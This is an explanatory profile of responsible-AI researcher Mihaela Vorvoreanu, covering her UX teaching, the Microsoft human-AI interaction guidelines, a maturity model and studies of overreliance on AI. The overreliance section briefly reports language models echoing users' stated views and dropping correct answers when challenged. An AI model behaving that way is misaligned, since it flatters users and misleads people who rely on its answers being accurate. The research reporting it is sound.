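# Mihaela Vorvoreanu: Career and Research on Responsible AI

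## What did Vorvoreanu study and teach before she joined Microsoft?

Mihaela Vorvoreanu, a responsible AI researcher at Microsoft, trained in communication and public relations and later taught design. Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair, safe, transparent and accountable to the people it affects. According to *Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Her Fight for Good AI* (2026), a profile from Global Innovation Exchange, the University of Washington institute where she also teaches, she spent more than fifteen years in academia before joining Microsoft, where she is a principal applied scientist.

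Vorvoreanu specialises in user experience (UX), which is how people perceive and use a product. UX researchers study that experience, and UX designers shape it. This matters for responsible AI because the harm a system does often depends on how people interpret it. A large language model, for instance, learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write essays, answer questions and produce code. It can also write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and the damage then depends on whether the reader notices, which the model's error rate doesn't measure. Vorvoreanu has studied how users interpret technology since her doctorate, which focused on corporate websites.

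### From public relations to technology

Vorvoreanu comes from Bucharest and earned her first degree in communication and public relations. She told Fairweather (2012), in *Educator Spotlight*, that she was in the first class to graduate from Romania's first public relations department. Most research in the field came from the United States, so she continued her studies there, earning an M.A. and a Ph.D. at Purdue University in Indiana. She taught public relations at the University of Dayton and at Clemson University before returning to Purdue as a professor. At Clemson, she was an assistant professor in the Department of Communication Studies, according to an undated interview on Search Engine People, a search marketing site.

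Her post at Purdue was in technology rather than communication. By May 2012 she was an assistant professor of computer graphics technology and of technology leadership and innovation. She no longer taught public relations by then, but she still studied social media. By 2015 she was an associate professor. In *Mihaela Vorvoreanu*, a Midwest UX conference profile from that year, she called herself a "UX prof" and invited employers to talk to her about interns.

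The move was less abrupt than the job titles suggest, because her advice on public relations was much the same as a UX designer would give about users. When Search Engine People asked her how a small business should plan its public relations on social media, she began with the business's publics, the groups an organisation has to deal with. She advised finding out who they are and how they behave, and spending at least a quarter of the business's resources on this, though she admitted to making up the figure. She had also found, in research with college students, that they thought it "creepy" when a company befriended them on Facebook. They did not expect companies there, and the request reminded them that someone was watching. But people had come to expect companies on Twitter, along with prompt customer service.

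### Website experience analysis

Vorvoreanu's doctoral dissertation, *Building and maintaining relationships online*, examined what happens when someone visits an organisation's public relations website. She described the visit along two dimensions, time and space. Over time, the visitor forms a first impression, explores and leaves. The spatial dimension consists of the site's modules, its elements and the functions of those elements. She then gathered data from students to connect the two dimensions and map their experience of the visit.

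To gather the data, she devised a research protocol, a set procedure that other researchers can follow. She called it "User Experience Analysis" in her dissertation and later renamed it website experience analysis, or WEA. Participants visit a site and answer questions about the experience, including questions about the relationship between the organisation and its publics. In one study, Vorvoreanu had 45 students examine nine corporate websites and answer such questions. Allen, in *Differences in cultural perception in websites*, a Purdue thesis, used the protocol to write a questionnaire that American and Chinese participants filled in as they went through a site. From the answers, Allen could identify which elements of the site participants were attending to when they considered a particular value, and so link their impressions to the elements that produced them.

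In *The New Dynamic of Corporate Media Relations*, Pettigrew catalogued the content of the online press rooms of all the Fortune 500 companies, with an interest in components that might support dialogue. A catalogue like this can cover hundreds of sites, and another researcher can check it, but it records only what companies have put online. It doesn't show whether a visitor who sees a contact form believes anyone will answer it. Pettigrew also interviewed print journalists about which components they valued, which partly fills this gap. WEA instead uses visitors' accounts of a visit they have just made.

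Vorvoreanu also thought website evaluation should look beyond ease of use, then its main concern. Her chapter *Web Site Experience Analysis* uses the example of Ready America, the US Department of Homeland Security's site on preparing for emergencies. A usability evaluation would establish whether people can find the information and get around the site. Vorvoreanu wanted to know, too, whether they understood it, whether it persuaded or frightened them, whether they found it credible, what they thought its authors intended, and how likely they were to do what it recommended.

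WEA is better at showing how a page creates an impression than at showing how often it does so among the public. Students are easy for a professor to recruit, but an investor or a journalist may read a corporate site differently. Giving participants a questionnaire about trust also makes them think about trust, which they might not have done otherwise.

Vorvoreanu developed the approach in a book chapter, *The public relations web site experience* (2007), and in the book *Web Site Public Relations*. Her students applied it to newer media. In a master's thesis Vorvoreanu supervised, *Understanding University Student Perceptions of Organizations Using Facebook Pages*, Sarver (2015) tested whether the protocol would work on Facebook. Sarver interviewed 15 students while they visited an organisation's page, and identified the interface elements that influenced their sense of trust, commitment,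 involvement, openness and dialogue.

### Mining engineering students' tweets

WEA depends on asking people questions in front of a screen. With Xin Chen and Krishna Madhavan, also at Purdue, Vorvoreanu studied what students wrote on social media without being asked by a researcher. They first used a commercial monitoring tool, in Chen, Vorvoreanu and Madhavan (2012), *Exploring Engineering Students’ College Experiences Using Social Media Monitoring Tool Radian6*, and later built their own method.

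Chen, Vorvoreanu and Madhavan published the study as *Mining Social Media Data for Understanding Students' Learning Experiences* (2014). Informal posts need a human reader, who can tell a joke from a complaint, but there are far too many posts for people to read. So they divided the work. First they read samples from about 25,000 tweets about engineering students' college life and sorted them by kind of problem, including heavy study load, lack of social engagement and sleep deprivation.

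Next they implemented a multi-label classifier, a program that can put the same tweet into several categories. For example, a student who is still awake at four in the morning over a problem set has both a study load problem and a sleep problem, and a program that had to choose one category would miss the other. Finally they used the algorithm to train a detector of student problems on about 35,000 tweets streamed from Purdue's location.

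People first read tweets to develop the categories, and software then applied those categories to a larger set, so the classifier can be no better than the categories. The study is better evidence of what kinds of problems engineering students have than of how many students have them, because students who tweet about their courses are not a random sample and contented students have less to tweet about. A location filter also collects posts from people nearby who are not students.

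This project is also in some tension with what students had told Vorvoreanu about Facebook, where they disliked being reminded that someone was watching. Twitter was more public, and Vorvoreanu thought each network had its own norms. Still, a university that ran such a detector over posts from its campus would be watching its students, even if it meant to help them.

### The UX design major at Purdue

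Her largest project at Purdue was creating a degree, and *Using an Experience Design Approach to Curriculum Creation* (Vorvoreanu and Connolly, 2015) explains how she and Connolly planned it. Employers wanted people who combined psychology, graphic design and programming, but found so few that the industry called them unicorns. Universities taught user-centred design mainly to graduate students, and Purdue's department of computer graphics technology had only one undergraduate course in it. Students in that course were asking for more, and applications to the department were slowing.

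Vorvoreanu and Patrick Connolly, the department's interim head, treated the new curriculum as a product, its future students as the users, the committees that could approve or block it as the clients, and employers, faculty and staff as stakeholders. After rounds of conversation with all of these groups, the two wrote a description of "Sarah", an imaginary graduate one year out of university, and asked where she worked and what she could do. They made her a woman because the programme aimed to recruit more women and under-represented minorities.

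UX designers often invent a character like this, called a persona, but they normally base it on research into existing users. Vorvoreanu and Connolly acknowledged that Sarah instead represented an ambition, and called her a "vision persona". They worked backward from her to the skills the degree would have to teach, and then to the courses.

They took the plan back to the people they had consulted. The industry advisers liked nearly all of it, but not the proposal to replace grades with badges for each competency. That proposal also fit poorly with the university's rules, so the new major kept ordinary courses and grades.

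The curriculum that survived had six strands: technical skills, visual and information design, user-centred design, humanities, entrepreneurship, and what the planners called global conscience, which covered languages and work abroad. The core courses were studios, long project classes that combined several strands, whereas most degrees would teach each strand in its own courses. In a learning studio, students at the same level work on projects under a professor's close supervision. In an experience studio, students from different years work together for outside clients, in something like a student-run consultancy.

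*Designing an Aesthetic Learner Experience* (Gray, Parsons and colleagues) identifies Vorvoreanu as the founder of the major and its former lead, and says that five faculty members, including her, designed the programme and its courses. According to *Vertical Integration in UX Design Studios* (Parsons, Rasche and colleagues, 2020), Colin Gray, Paul Parsons and Nancy Rasche arrived in August 2015, when the framework already existed on paper. Gray led the creation of the first, second and fifth learning studios. Parsons was lead designer of the third and helped to design the second and fifth. Rasche designed and led the experience studio. Austin Toombs, who came in 2017, worked on the third and fourth learning studios. So Vorvoreanu and Connolly made the early plan, and these four colleagues created much of what students encountered in class.

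Vorvoreanu, Gray, Parsons and Rasche presented the teaching model in *Advancing UX Education*, a paper for CHI 2017, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. UXP2, a Purdue research group, lists her as first author. In June 2017, Gray, Vorvoreanu and colleagues also presented the model to a teaching audience in *Transforming User Experience Design Education Through Integrated Learning*. Their slides show how it had changed since 2015. The names of the strands no longer included entrepreneurship and humanities, and design philosophy, research methods and teamwork had been added.

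The learning studios ran over several semesters and got progressively harder. Students started with rough sketches of screens, then moved on to polished ones, physical products, and finally services and strategy. They learned to observe, interview and run usability tests, and the syllabus included the ethical obligations of designers and the social impact of their work. In the experience studio, first-year students contributed to a team, second-year students were responsible for particular activities, and third-year students managed the project and mentored the others.

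The programme opened in 2016. Gray, in *“Scaling Up” and Adapting to Crisis*, calls it one of the first undergraduate UX degrees in the United States, as does *Mihaela Vorvoreanu*, an older Microsoft staff page. Parsons and colleagues report that it grew from 15 students in early 2016 to more than 100 in early 2020. This growth strained the model. In January 2020 the introductory studio had 45 students in a format the faculty had designed for 20, and older students took on more of the mentoring and feedback. The experience studio was still running in spring 2026, with 15 teams, according to Purdue University's *Experience Studio Semester History*.

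These figures are good evidence that students wanted the degree, but the evidence that it taught them better than separate courses would have is weaker. The 2017 presentation refers to early evaluation data on students' skills, and its slides quote some delighted students, including one who had never taken a course "so tasking, yet so enjoyable". Nobody compared the degree's students with similar students on a conventional degree.

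Vorvoreanu's method at Microsoft resembles the one she used at Purdue. She told Global Innovation Exchange that much of her work lies in understanding the people who build AI and their constraints, so that her guidance fits the way they work. At Purdue, she had likewise consulted the committees and employers before designing any courses. She credits a liberal arts education with teaching her to ask who needs a technology and whether anyone should build it, but she does not credit any particular Purdue study with shaping her work on AI. She has also dropped some academic habits. She said scholars like elegant processes that fit in a diagram, but such diagrams look naive from inside a company.

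## What did she build in Microsoft's Aether group?

Vorvoreanu had joined Microsoft by May 2019, when she presented papers from her work there at CHI with two groups of co-authors. She listed both Purdue and Microsoft Research as affiliations on one of the papers, so the two jobs may have overlapped. At Microsoft she became director of UX research and education for Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), the company's internal research and advisory body on AI ethics.

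### An adviser without a veto

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, Aether brought together staff who knew about AI, ethics, law and policy, in a main committee and several working groups. In 2017 one of these groups proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI. A product met the criteria if its use or misuse had a significant chance of seriously injuring someone, damaging their legal position or life opportunities, or restricting their human rights. A review committee examined such products before deployment.

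Aether could only make recommendations. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes it as a non-binding body that promoted fairly vague principles and could neither make nor enforce policy. But Horvitz, who has chaired the committee, reports that its reviews led Microsoft to turn down or limit some customers' projects. Both accounts can be true, since executives can choose to follow an advisory committee's recommendations.

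In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the sensitive-use reviews. The Office also worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, the rules that Microsoft's product teams must follow. Aether kept the advisory work. It organises "Laser" studies, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on a new technology and report to senior leaders. Two of these studies examined GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and the language model GPT-4, months before their general release.

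Aether still appears to exist in that form. *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard* (2026), an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, quotes Microsoft in May 2026 naming the committee alongside the Office. That is weak evidence of how much Aether now does, but authority clearly lies elsewhere. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a Responsible AI Council led by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the programme. The Office supported more than 450 sensitive-use reviews in the year to June 2026.

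Vorvoreanu's job suited Aether, which had to persuade people. Microsoft says her work informs guidance and tools for practicing responsible AI. She studied AI products as well as the people who build them, and her staff page once included a call for volunteers for a study of ChatGPT plugins.

### From 168 recommendations to 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known work from her early years at Microsoft and won an honourable mention at CHI. Saleema Amershi led the research, and Vorvoreanu is third of the 13 authors. They don't say who did which part, so the guidelines are best treated as the team's work.

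Established rules of interface design call for software to be consistent and prevent errors. AI features make both difficult because they may respond differently when the lighting changes, after an update, or from one user to the next, and they will sometimes be wrong. Researchers had published advice on this for 20 years, but it was scattered across many conferences and often appeared as a suggestion near the end of a paper about something else. On Microsoft's web page about the project, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a practitioner complains, "There aren't any real rules and we don't have a lot of tools."

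The team collected 168 recommendations from research papers, public articles and industry guidelines, including Microsoft's own. Three members sorted these into 35 concepts and discarded the unusable ones, which left 20 guidelines. They dropped "build trust" because it was too vague to design for, "display output effectively" because it applied to any software, and "establish that the bot is not human" because it was too specific to one kind of product.

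Eleven team members then spent an hour each looking for places where AI products followed or broke the guidelines, covering 13 products or features. They merged overlapping guidelines, dropped some that nobody could observe in an interface, and split any that combined several instructions. One about invoking, correcting and dismissing an AI service became three. This left 18 guidelines, each a short instruction beginning with a verb. Two apply when a person first uses the system, four during use, five when the system is wrong, and seven over time.

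For the main test, the team recruited 49 practitioners, mostly UX researchers and designers, and 20 popular products, only two of them from Microsoft. The products came from ten categories, including email, web search, voice assistants and music recommendation. Each participant took one AI feature of a product they already knew, looked for examples of every guideline being applied or violated, and rated how clear the guidelines were. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 examples:

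| Participants' judgment | Number |
|---|---|
| Guideline applied | 313 |
| Guideline violated | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| Guideline does not apply | 106 |

Violations were nearly as common as applications, so the list went beyond describing existing industry practice. Participants confused some of the guidelines, and the team reworded nine. Eleven more experts compared the old and new wordings and preferred the new wording for all but one guideline. Five of them still found it hard to tell guidelines 1 and 2 apart.

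### Three guidelines on one route planner

Guideline 1 is to make clear what the system can do. One participant thought an app did this well because its search bar showed example searches.

The same app failed Guideline 2, which is to make clear how well the system can do its job. It gave an arrival time without indicating how accurate its estimates were, and didn't show at the end of the journey how close the estimate had been. A designer might instead show a range, say 25 to 40 minutes, so that someone with a train to catch could plan for 40.

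Guideline 11 is to make clear why the system did what it did. The app labelled its suggestion the "best route" without giving any criteria, whereas a competitor labelled its route the fastest. A driver who knows that a route was chosen for speed can sensibly refuse it if she would rather avoid a toll.

In the study, products broke guidelines 2 and 11 much more often than they followed them. Guideline 11 was among the most often broken, even though researchers had been working on AI explanations for years. Some companies have reasons not to explain their systems. If a search engine fully explained its rankings, for example, website owners would use the explanation to game them. But users who don't know how often a system errs, or why it chose something, have little basis for deciding whether to check its output. Vorvoreanu later studied this problem in her research on overreliance.

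The study is good evidence that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products, but much weaker evidence that following them helps users. The participants were looking for examples, and nobody measured whether people did better with products that followed the guidelines. The team also recruited through mailing lists at one large software company, though 11 participants were interns from universities around the world. The team chose guidelines that an evaluator can check by looking at an interface, which leaves out decisions made inside the model. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that a product could follow their guidelines on social norms and bias and still affect people's livelihoods.

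### Finding and fixing bias in an interface

Participants also found those two guidelines, to match social norms and to mitigate social biases, the least clear. One wrote that a navigation app could not be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another, also looking at a navigation product, noticed that the walking directions had no setting for walking speed and so assumed a healthy user. People tend to miss biases that don't affect them, and telling designers to mitigate bias won't help much if they can't see any.

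Vorvoreanu's other CHI paper that year, *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* (Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), tested a method for this problem called GenderMag, which co-author Margaret Burnett of Oregon State University had helped to develop. Evaluators go through a product step by step as a persona, asking whether that person would know what to do. "Abby" is cautious with new technology and wants full information before acting, a style more common among women, while "Tim" likes to tinker. Two analysts applied the method to Microsoft Academic, a search engine for scholarly papers. They found, for example, that a filter for institutions looked like a chart because it had publication counts beside the names. The redesign removed the counts, shortened the list from ten institutions to five, and showed which filters were on. Ten people then tried a paper prototype of the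 original, and ten others tried the new version. Failures fell from 13 to 6. Women failed twice as often as men on the original, but the gap disappeared on the new version. The sample was small, and redesigning the citation tool made no difference, with four people failing on each version. But the researchers did measure whether users fared better, which the guidelines study had not done.

### The HAX Toolkit

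Vorvoreanu told Global Innovation Exchange that the guidelines became the HAX Toolkit, Microsoft's Human-AI Experience tools for planning how AI features should behave towards people. Its Design Library contains design patterns, which are reusable solutions, and examples of each guideline. Its Workbook helps a team decide which guidelines to apply and how.

Teams need help with that choice because the guidelines can conflict. A complex model may be better at learning from a user's behaviour (guideline 13), but it can also make it harder to tell the user how an action will change future results (guideline 16).

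Teams may also use such material in ways its makers didn't plan. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) studied Google's comparable People + AI Guidebook in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*. Practitioners used it to solve design problems, but also to teach, talk to colleagues in other roles and write internal resources. They wanted more help with the earliest stage, when a team decides what problem to solve. The Microsoft guidelines have a similar gap. They help improve an AI feature that somebody has already decided to build, but don't address Vorvoreanu's own earlier question of whether anyone should build it.

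Vorvoreanu also worked with Tianyi Li, Derek DeBellis and Amershi on ways to test designs before engineering starts. Their paper, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, uses the guidelines as a case study. In a factorial survey, a social science method, people read short scenarios that differ only in details the researchers have chosen. For example, some might read about a route planner that gives a single arrival time, and others about one that gives a range. If the second group thinks better of the product, then before anyone writes code, the team has evidence that a range is the better design. In a review of a year's research by Aether contributors, Microsoft presents this kind of early testing as a way to avoid costly failures and redesigns. The method measures what people think of a described product, but they might behave differently with a real one, whose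 mistakes would affect them.

The guidelines predate generative AI chatbots, and the closest thing to one in the 2019 test was a voice assistant setting a reminder. The toolkit added patterns, examples and a planning process, but it is still built around the same 18 guidelines, some of which are harder to follow in a chatbot. A designer can list what a route planner does, but a chatbot will attempt almost anything. Its accuracy also varies from one question to the next, so a general warning that it makes mistakes does little to help a user judge a particular answer. Guideline 11 is also harder to follow because a chatbot can give a plausible reason for its answer that has little to do with how it produced that answer.

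In 2019 the team discarded the recommendation "establish that the bot is not human" as too narrow for a general list, but it also proved relevant later. By 2026 Microsoft had a policy on sensitive interactions that required product teams to use techniques to counter human-like behaviour and to help users avoid emotional entanglement with AI.

### A maturity model for organisations

Designers need time and permission to follow guidelines, and whether they have both depends largely on their employer. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the employer. A maturity model describes the stages an organisation goes through as it gets better at something, so that staff can judge where they are and what to do next. Such models existed for AI in general, privacy and security, but the team found none for responsible AI.

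They started by interviewing 47 responsible AI specialists and product team members, in and outside Microsoft. They asked the interviewees to give examples of practices they had seen and say which seemed more or less mature. They used the answers to draft a set of dimensions, or aspects of an organisation's work. Then 56 experts inside Microsoft helped them check the dimensions, find gaps and write the levels. Ninety people took part in total, some of them evidently in both rounds.

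The result has 24 dimensions in three groups. The first group, organisational foundations, includes leadership, policy and tools. The second, team approach, covers how people work together, and the third, responsible AI practice, covers specific tasks such as identifying and measuring risks. The groups form a pyramid with the foundations at the bottom, because a team will struggle to measure risks if its leaders give it no time or budget. Each dimension has five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading.

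One dimension is timing, or how early a team thinks about responsible AI. Imagine a team building a tool to screen job applications:

- **Latent:** The team sets aside no time for the subject, and meets its first requirement when it thinks the product is finished.
- **Emerging:** It makes time partway through, discovers a problem and has to redo a lot of work.
- **Developing:** It starts early, but without UX researchers or designers.
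- **Realizing:** It considers responsible AI from the start, and UX work begins before anyone develops the model.
- **Leading:** It raises the question before it has a product idea, and earlier research with users informs what it decides to build. The applicants might turn out to need something other than a screening tool.

The third and fourth levels differ largely in whether UX staff join early. Two other dimensions concern how colleagues see UX and how ready UX staff are to work on AI. There is a good argument for involving UX staff early, since a plan is easier to change than a finished product. But the model came from a UX research team, which one would expect to favor this. Lawyers or security engineers might have drawn the levels differently.

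### Why tools go unused

Tools are another dimension, but Vorvoreanu and colleagues warn that practitioners also need incentives and requirements to use them. *All the Tools, None of the Motivation*, another paper by Vorvoreanu, Amy Heger and Samir Passi, examines why tools go unused when an organisation gives its staff no reason to use them. For example, a product manager's performance review might depend on releasing a feature by June, when a fairness test is likely to reveal problems that would delay it. She then has a reason not to run the test, even if it is free and well designed.

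The maturity model's leadership dimension describes how this looks across a company. At the second level, the company publishes principles but its top executives provide no budget or staff, and a few passionate people do whatever work gets done. At the third, the company encourages the work without rewarding it, and managers cite the pressure to ship. Only a company at the top level gives every AI team an incentive to do the work and holds back products with major known risks.

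Vorvoreanu later studied passionate advocates of responsible AI. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 of them, 16 at one large technology company. Only eight had this work in their job descriptions. Their colleagues were sometimes unaware of responsible AI, or couldn't see what it had to do with their product. The researchers identified 14 strategies that advocates used in response, such as tying the work to business goals or presenting it as something people already did. The advocacy was often unpaid and unrecognised, and it took an emotional toll. The interviewees had chosen to call themselves advocates, so the study can't show how common such people are, or how their colleagues would describe the same arguments. The study returned Vorvoreanu to her original field, communication, as the factor that decides whether a tool gets used.

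### What a company's own model can show

The maturity model is a careful record of what about 90 practitioners regarded as good practice in the early 2020s. A team can use it to see which conditions its work depends on, and managers and engineers can use it to discuss specific points of disagreement. Vorvoreanu and colleagues recommend that leaders and teams both assess every dimension, and treat any difference between their answers as a sign that something needs work. They advise against adding up an overall score, because the top level for tools matters less than the top level for leadership. They also advise against using the model to punish anyone.

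The maturity model cannot show that Microsoft is mature in responsible AI, or that a company at the fifth level harms fewer people than one at the second. Organisations that use the model rate themselves, and Microsoft employees wrote its levels with the help of Microsoft experts. When they published it in May 2023, they had not yet piloted it with teams, and they called the top level "highly aspirational". The follow-up, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), presents the framework as an initial step towards a maturity model.

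Microsoft now promotes the maturity model mainly for planning. The project's web page, *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023, updated October 2025), suggests a workshop where people from different business units pick a few dimensions for the next six months, choose a target level for each and list what they need to do. That is a sensible use of a model built from expert opinion. To test whether the levels predict anything, outside researchers would have to assess many companies and then compare the harm their products did.

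## What did her research find about people trusting AI too much?

From 2022, much of Vorvoreanu's research was about overreliance, which means accepting incorrect or incomplete AI outputs. Her main co-author was Samir Passi, a user researcher at Microsoft who also worked with her on the studies of unused tools and of responsible AI advocates. Overreliance is related to trust, but it is an action rather than an attitude. Someone can trust a system and still check its answer, or distrust it and accept the answer anyway because a deadline is close.

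Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, reviewed about 60 papers on how overreliance happens, how to measure it and how to reduce it. In their account, people over-rely when they overestimate the system or underestimate themselves, and they seldom intend to hand over responsibility. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe several mechanisms from the wider literature, including automation bias (favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence) and cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's thinking). Circumstances can also lead people to over-rely. For example, a programmer who knows enough to find the security hole in generated code may still accept the code because the interface makes that easy and her employer treats the tool as an authority.

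Overreliance first leads to mistakes, and people who discover enough of them may stop trusting the system. They may then under-rely on it, rejecting or ignoring correct outputs. Overreliance also weakens human oversight, the work people do to direct, check and correct an AI system. Policymakers often want a person to review AI outputs, but this doesn't protect anyone if the reviewer approves everything.

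*Overreliance Mechanisms and Mitigations* (2026), a short summary of the review, lists some remedies that looked promising: teaching users the basics of how an AI feature works, warning them during onboarding that overreliance is common, prompting them to reflect on their own thinking, and monitoring reliance after release, because trust changes over time. However, most experiments in this field had tested systems that gave one recommendation at a time, such as a label for an image. Generative AI produces text, images or code, which gives people much more to check.

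### Why generative AI is harder to check

Two years later, Passi and Vorvoreanu returned to the subject with Shipi Dhanorkar, another Microsoft user researcher. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* drew on about 50 papers. The researchers' goal was appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct AI outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

Checking a whole travel itinerary takes more effort than checking an autocomplete suggestion, so people often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate. Asking again may not help, since the same question can produce a different answer. Asking "Are you sure?" may not help either, because it can lead a model to apologise and replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Passi and colleagues give the example of a model that changes its answer to say the Taj Mahal is in Australia. Models also tend to echo their users. In one set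 of tests from 2022, more than 90% of answers to philosophical questions matched the views users gave when introducing themselves.

An output can also be partly correct. If an itinerary lists the right museum but the wrong opening hours, it isn't sensible to accept or reject the whole thing. For some outputs, such as creative writing, there may be no correct answer to compare against.

For this reason, the three researchers adopted a distinction from the computer scientists Fok and Weld between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the user's strategy. Suppose a person is usually right 60% of the time on a task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and accepts the system's answer, which turns out to be wrong. She over-relied if judged by the outcome, but she relied appropriately if judged by her strategy, because she had good reason to expect the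 system to do better than she would.

Judging by strategy is fairer to users, who have to decide before they know the outcome. But it requires them to know how accurate the system is on that kind of task, and most don't. They need a good mental model, a working idea of what the system does, how it works and where it fails. Judging by strategy can also be too forgiving when a single error could do serious harm. A nurse who has good reason to trust a system's drug doses should probably still check an unusual one.

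### Measuring reliance

Most studies still judge reliance by outcome, which is easier to measure. Passi and colleagues describe two measures from work by Schemmer and others. Correct AI reliance is the percentage of correct outputs that the user agrees with. Correct self-reliance is the percentage of incorrect outputs that the user disagrees with.

For example, if an AI system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a user accepts 72 of those correct answers, the user's correct AI reliance is 72 out of 80, or 90%. If the user also accepts 12 of the 20 incorrect answers and rejects the other 8, their correct self-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A user who accepts every answer has 100% correct AI reliance and 0% correct self-reliance.

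Both users get 80 correct answers. The first accepted 72 correct answers from the system and corrected 8 wrong ones, but she also overruled it 8 times when it was correct. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish someone who checks, with mixed success, from someone who doesn't check at all. Passi and colleagues also suggest the simpler test of whether the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Neither user passes it, since the system alone would also have got 80.

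These percentages can overstate how much people rely on the system, because a user who agrees with a correct answer may have known it already. Many researchers now ask participants to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. This design helps show whether the advice influenced people, but it also makes them think about the question before they see the AI's answer, which they may not do at work.

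### An experiment with expressions of doubt

Vorvoreanu also helped test whether wording a language model's answers with doubt makes people rely less on the wrong ones. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which Princeton researcher Sunnie Kim led, mostly during an internship at Microsoft. Vorvoreanu is the third of the paper's five authors.

In September 2023 the team collected 656 responses from online workers in the United States and kept 404 after quality checks. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Participants could use any source, including a web search. Most also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A". The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and made small changes. They chose the questions so that four of the system's answers were right and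 four were wrong.

The team randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw the AI system's answers unchanged. For another, half the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". A third group saw impersonal wording instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The last group had no AI system.

| Group | People | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
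|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Doubt worded in the first person made people agree with the system less often and answer correctly more often. Doubt worded impersonally had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The wording may have changed what people thought the doubt was about. People who saw impersonal doubt were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question, while those who saw first-person doubt were more likely to blame the system.

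People without AI had the highest accuracy. Nearly all of them searched the internet, whereas people who saw AI answers that expressed no uncertainty searched for only about a fifth of the questions. This group was more accurate than people without AI on questions the system got right (88.5% against 77.9%), but much less accurate on questions it got wrong (33.0% against 64.7%).

The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Still, when the system was wrong, participants in the first-person group were accurate 52.0% of the time if it expressed doubt and 43.6% if it didn't. When the system was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. A system that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should help people more, but language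 models' expressed confidence was often a poor indicator of their accuracy.

Copilot's answers in the study date from July 2023, and current systems are far more accurate. The researchers also chose the questions so that half the answers would be wrong, so that proportion doesn't show how often Copilot was wrong in general. People may also be more careful about their own symptoms than about questions set by researchers. The study is good evidence that a few words can change how people use an answer, but the percentages are specific to that experiment.

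First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. They averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubts. A company that sells such a system has a reason to avoid the wording that worked best. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that working for a technology company influenced their questions and study design, and they call for research on overreliance from universities and civil society. Even so, they published the finding that people did best without answers taken from that company's own product.

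### Three barriers

By 2024 Vorvoreanu was leading a group from across Microsoft that worked on appropriate reliance, particularly in the company's Copilot products. In a talk that September, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu (2024) described three barriers that the company's internal research had found.

One finding is that most people, even advanced users, think of generative AI as traditional web search. But a search engine points to existing pages, while a language model composes new text. Vorvoreanu had made a similar argument the year before in the Cohere Podcast episode *Responsible AI* (2023), asking listeners to think of language models as systems of fabrication and not just of information retrieval. She also challenged the term "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements. An article from United Nations University similarly argues that a hallucination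 is a failure of perception, and a model never perceived anything. "Fabrication" has the advantage of covering true statements too, since a model composes them the same way as false ones.

A writer on the University of Sussex's blog, in *Fakery, Fallacy and Faults, but the AI is no Fraud* (2024), objected that "fabrication" implies a purpose, and often dishonesty, and that language models have neither. The word also fits less well when a product searches for documents and then writes an answer from them, because the product does retrieve information, though it may still summarise it wrongly.

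Another barrier is that people are not inclined to verify AI outputs. Companies commonly respond with a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect, which Vorvoreanu calls the "warning sticker" strategy. She thinks this is partly useful, and that people seem to have learned the message. But the notice doesn't cover incomplete answers, so people may not look for what is missing. Vorvoreanu didn't want people to check everything, though. She cited Eric Horvitz and Abigail Sellen, who compared the vigilance that generative AI requires with that of airline pilots, who have years of training. She hoped products could require less.

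The remaining barrier is that answers are hard to verify. Products usually cite sources the way a school or research paper does, so the user has to open a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. Vorvoreanu argued that the format itself discourages checking, because people associate citations with rigour.

Her talk included no sample sizes or percentages for these findings, so outsiders can't judge how common each barrier is. Microsoft also sells the products her group studied, and has a commercial interest in people trusting them enough to keep using them. That interest partly overlaps with users' interests, since people misled by a bad answer may abandon a product. The interests differ when a safeguard makes a product slower or less pleasant to use.

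### From barriers to a design framework

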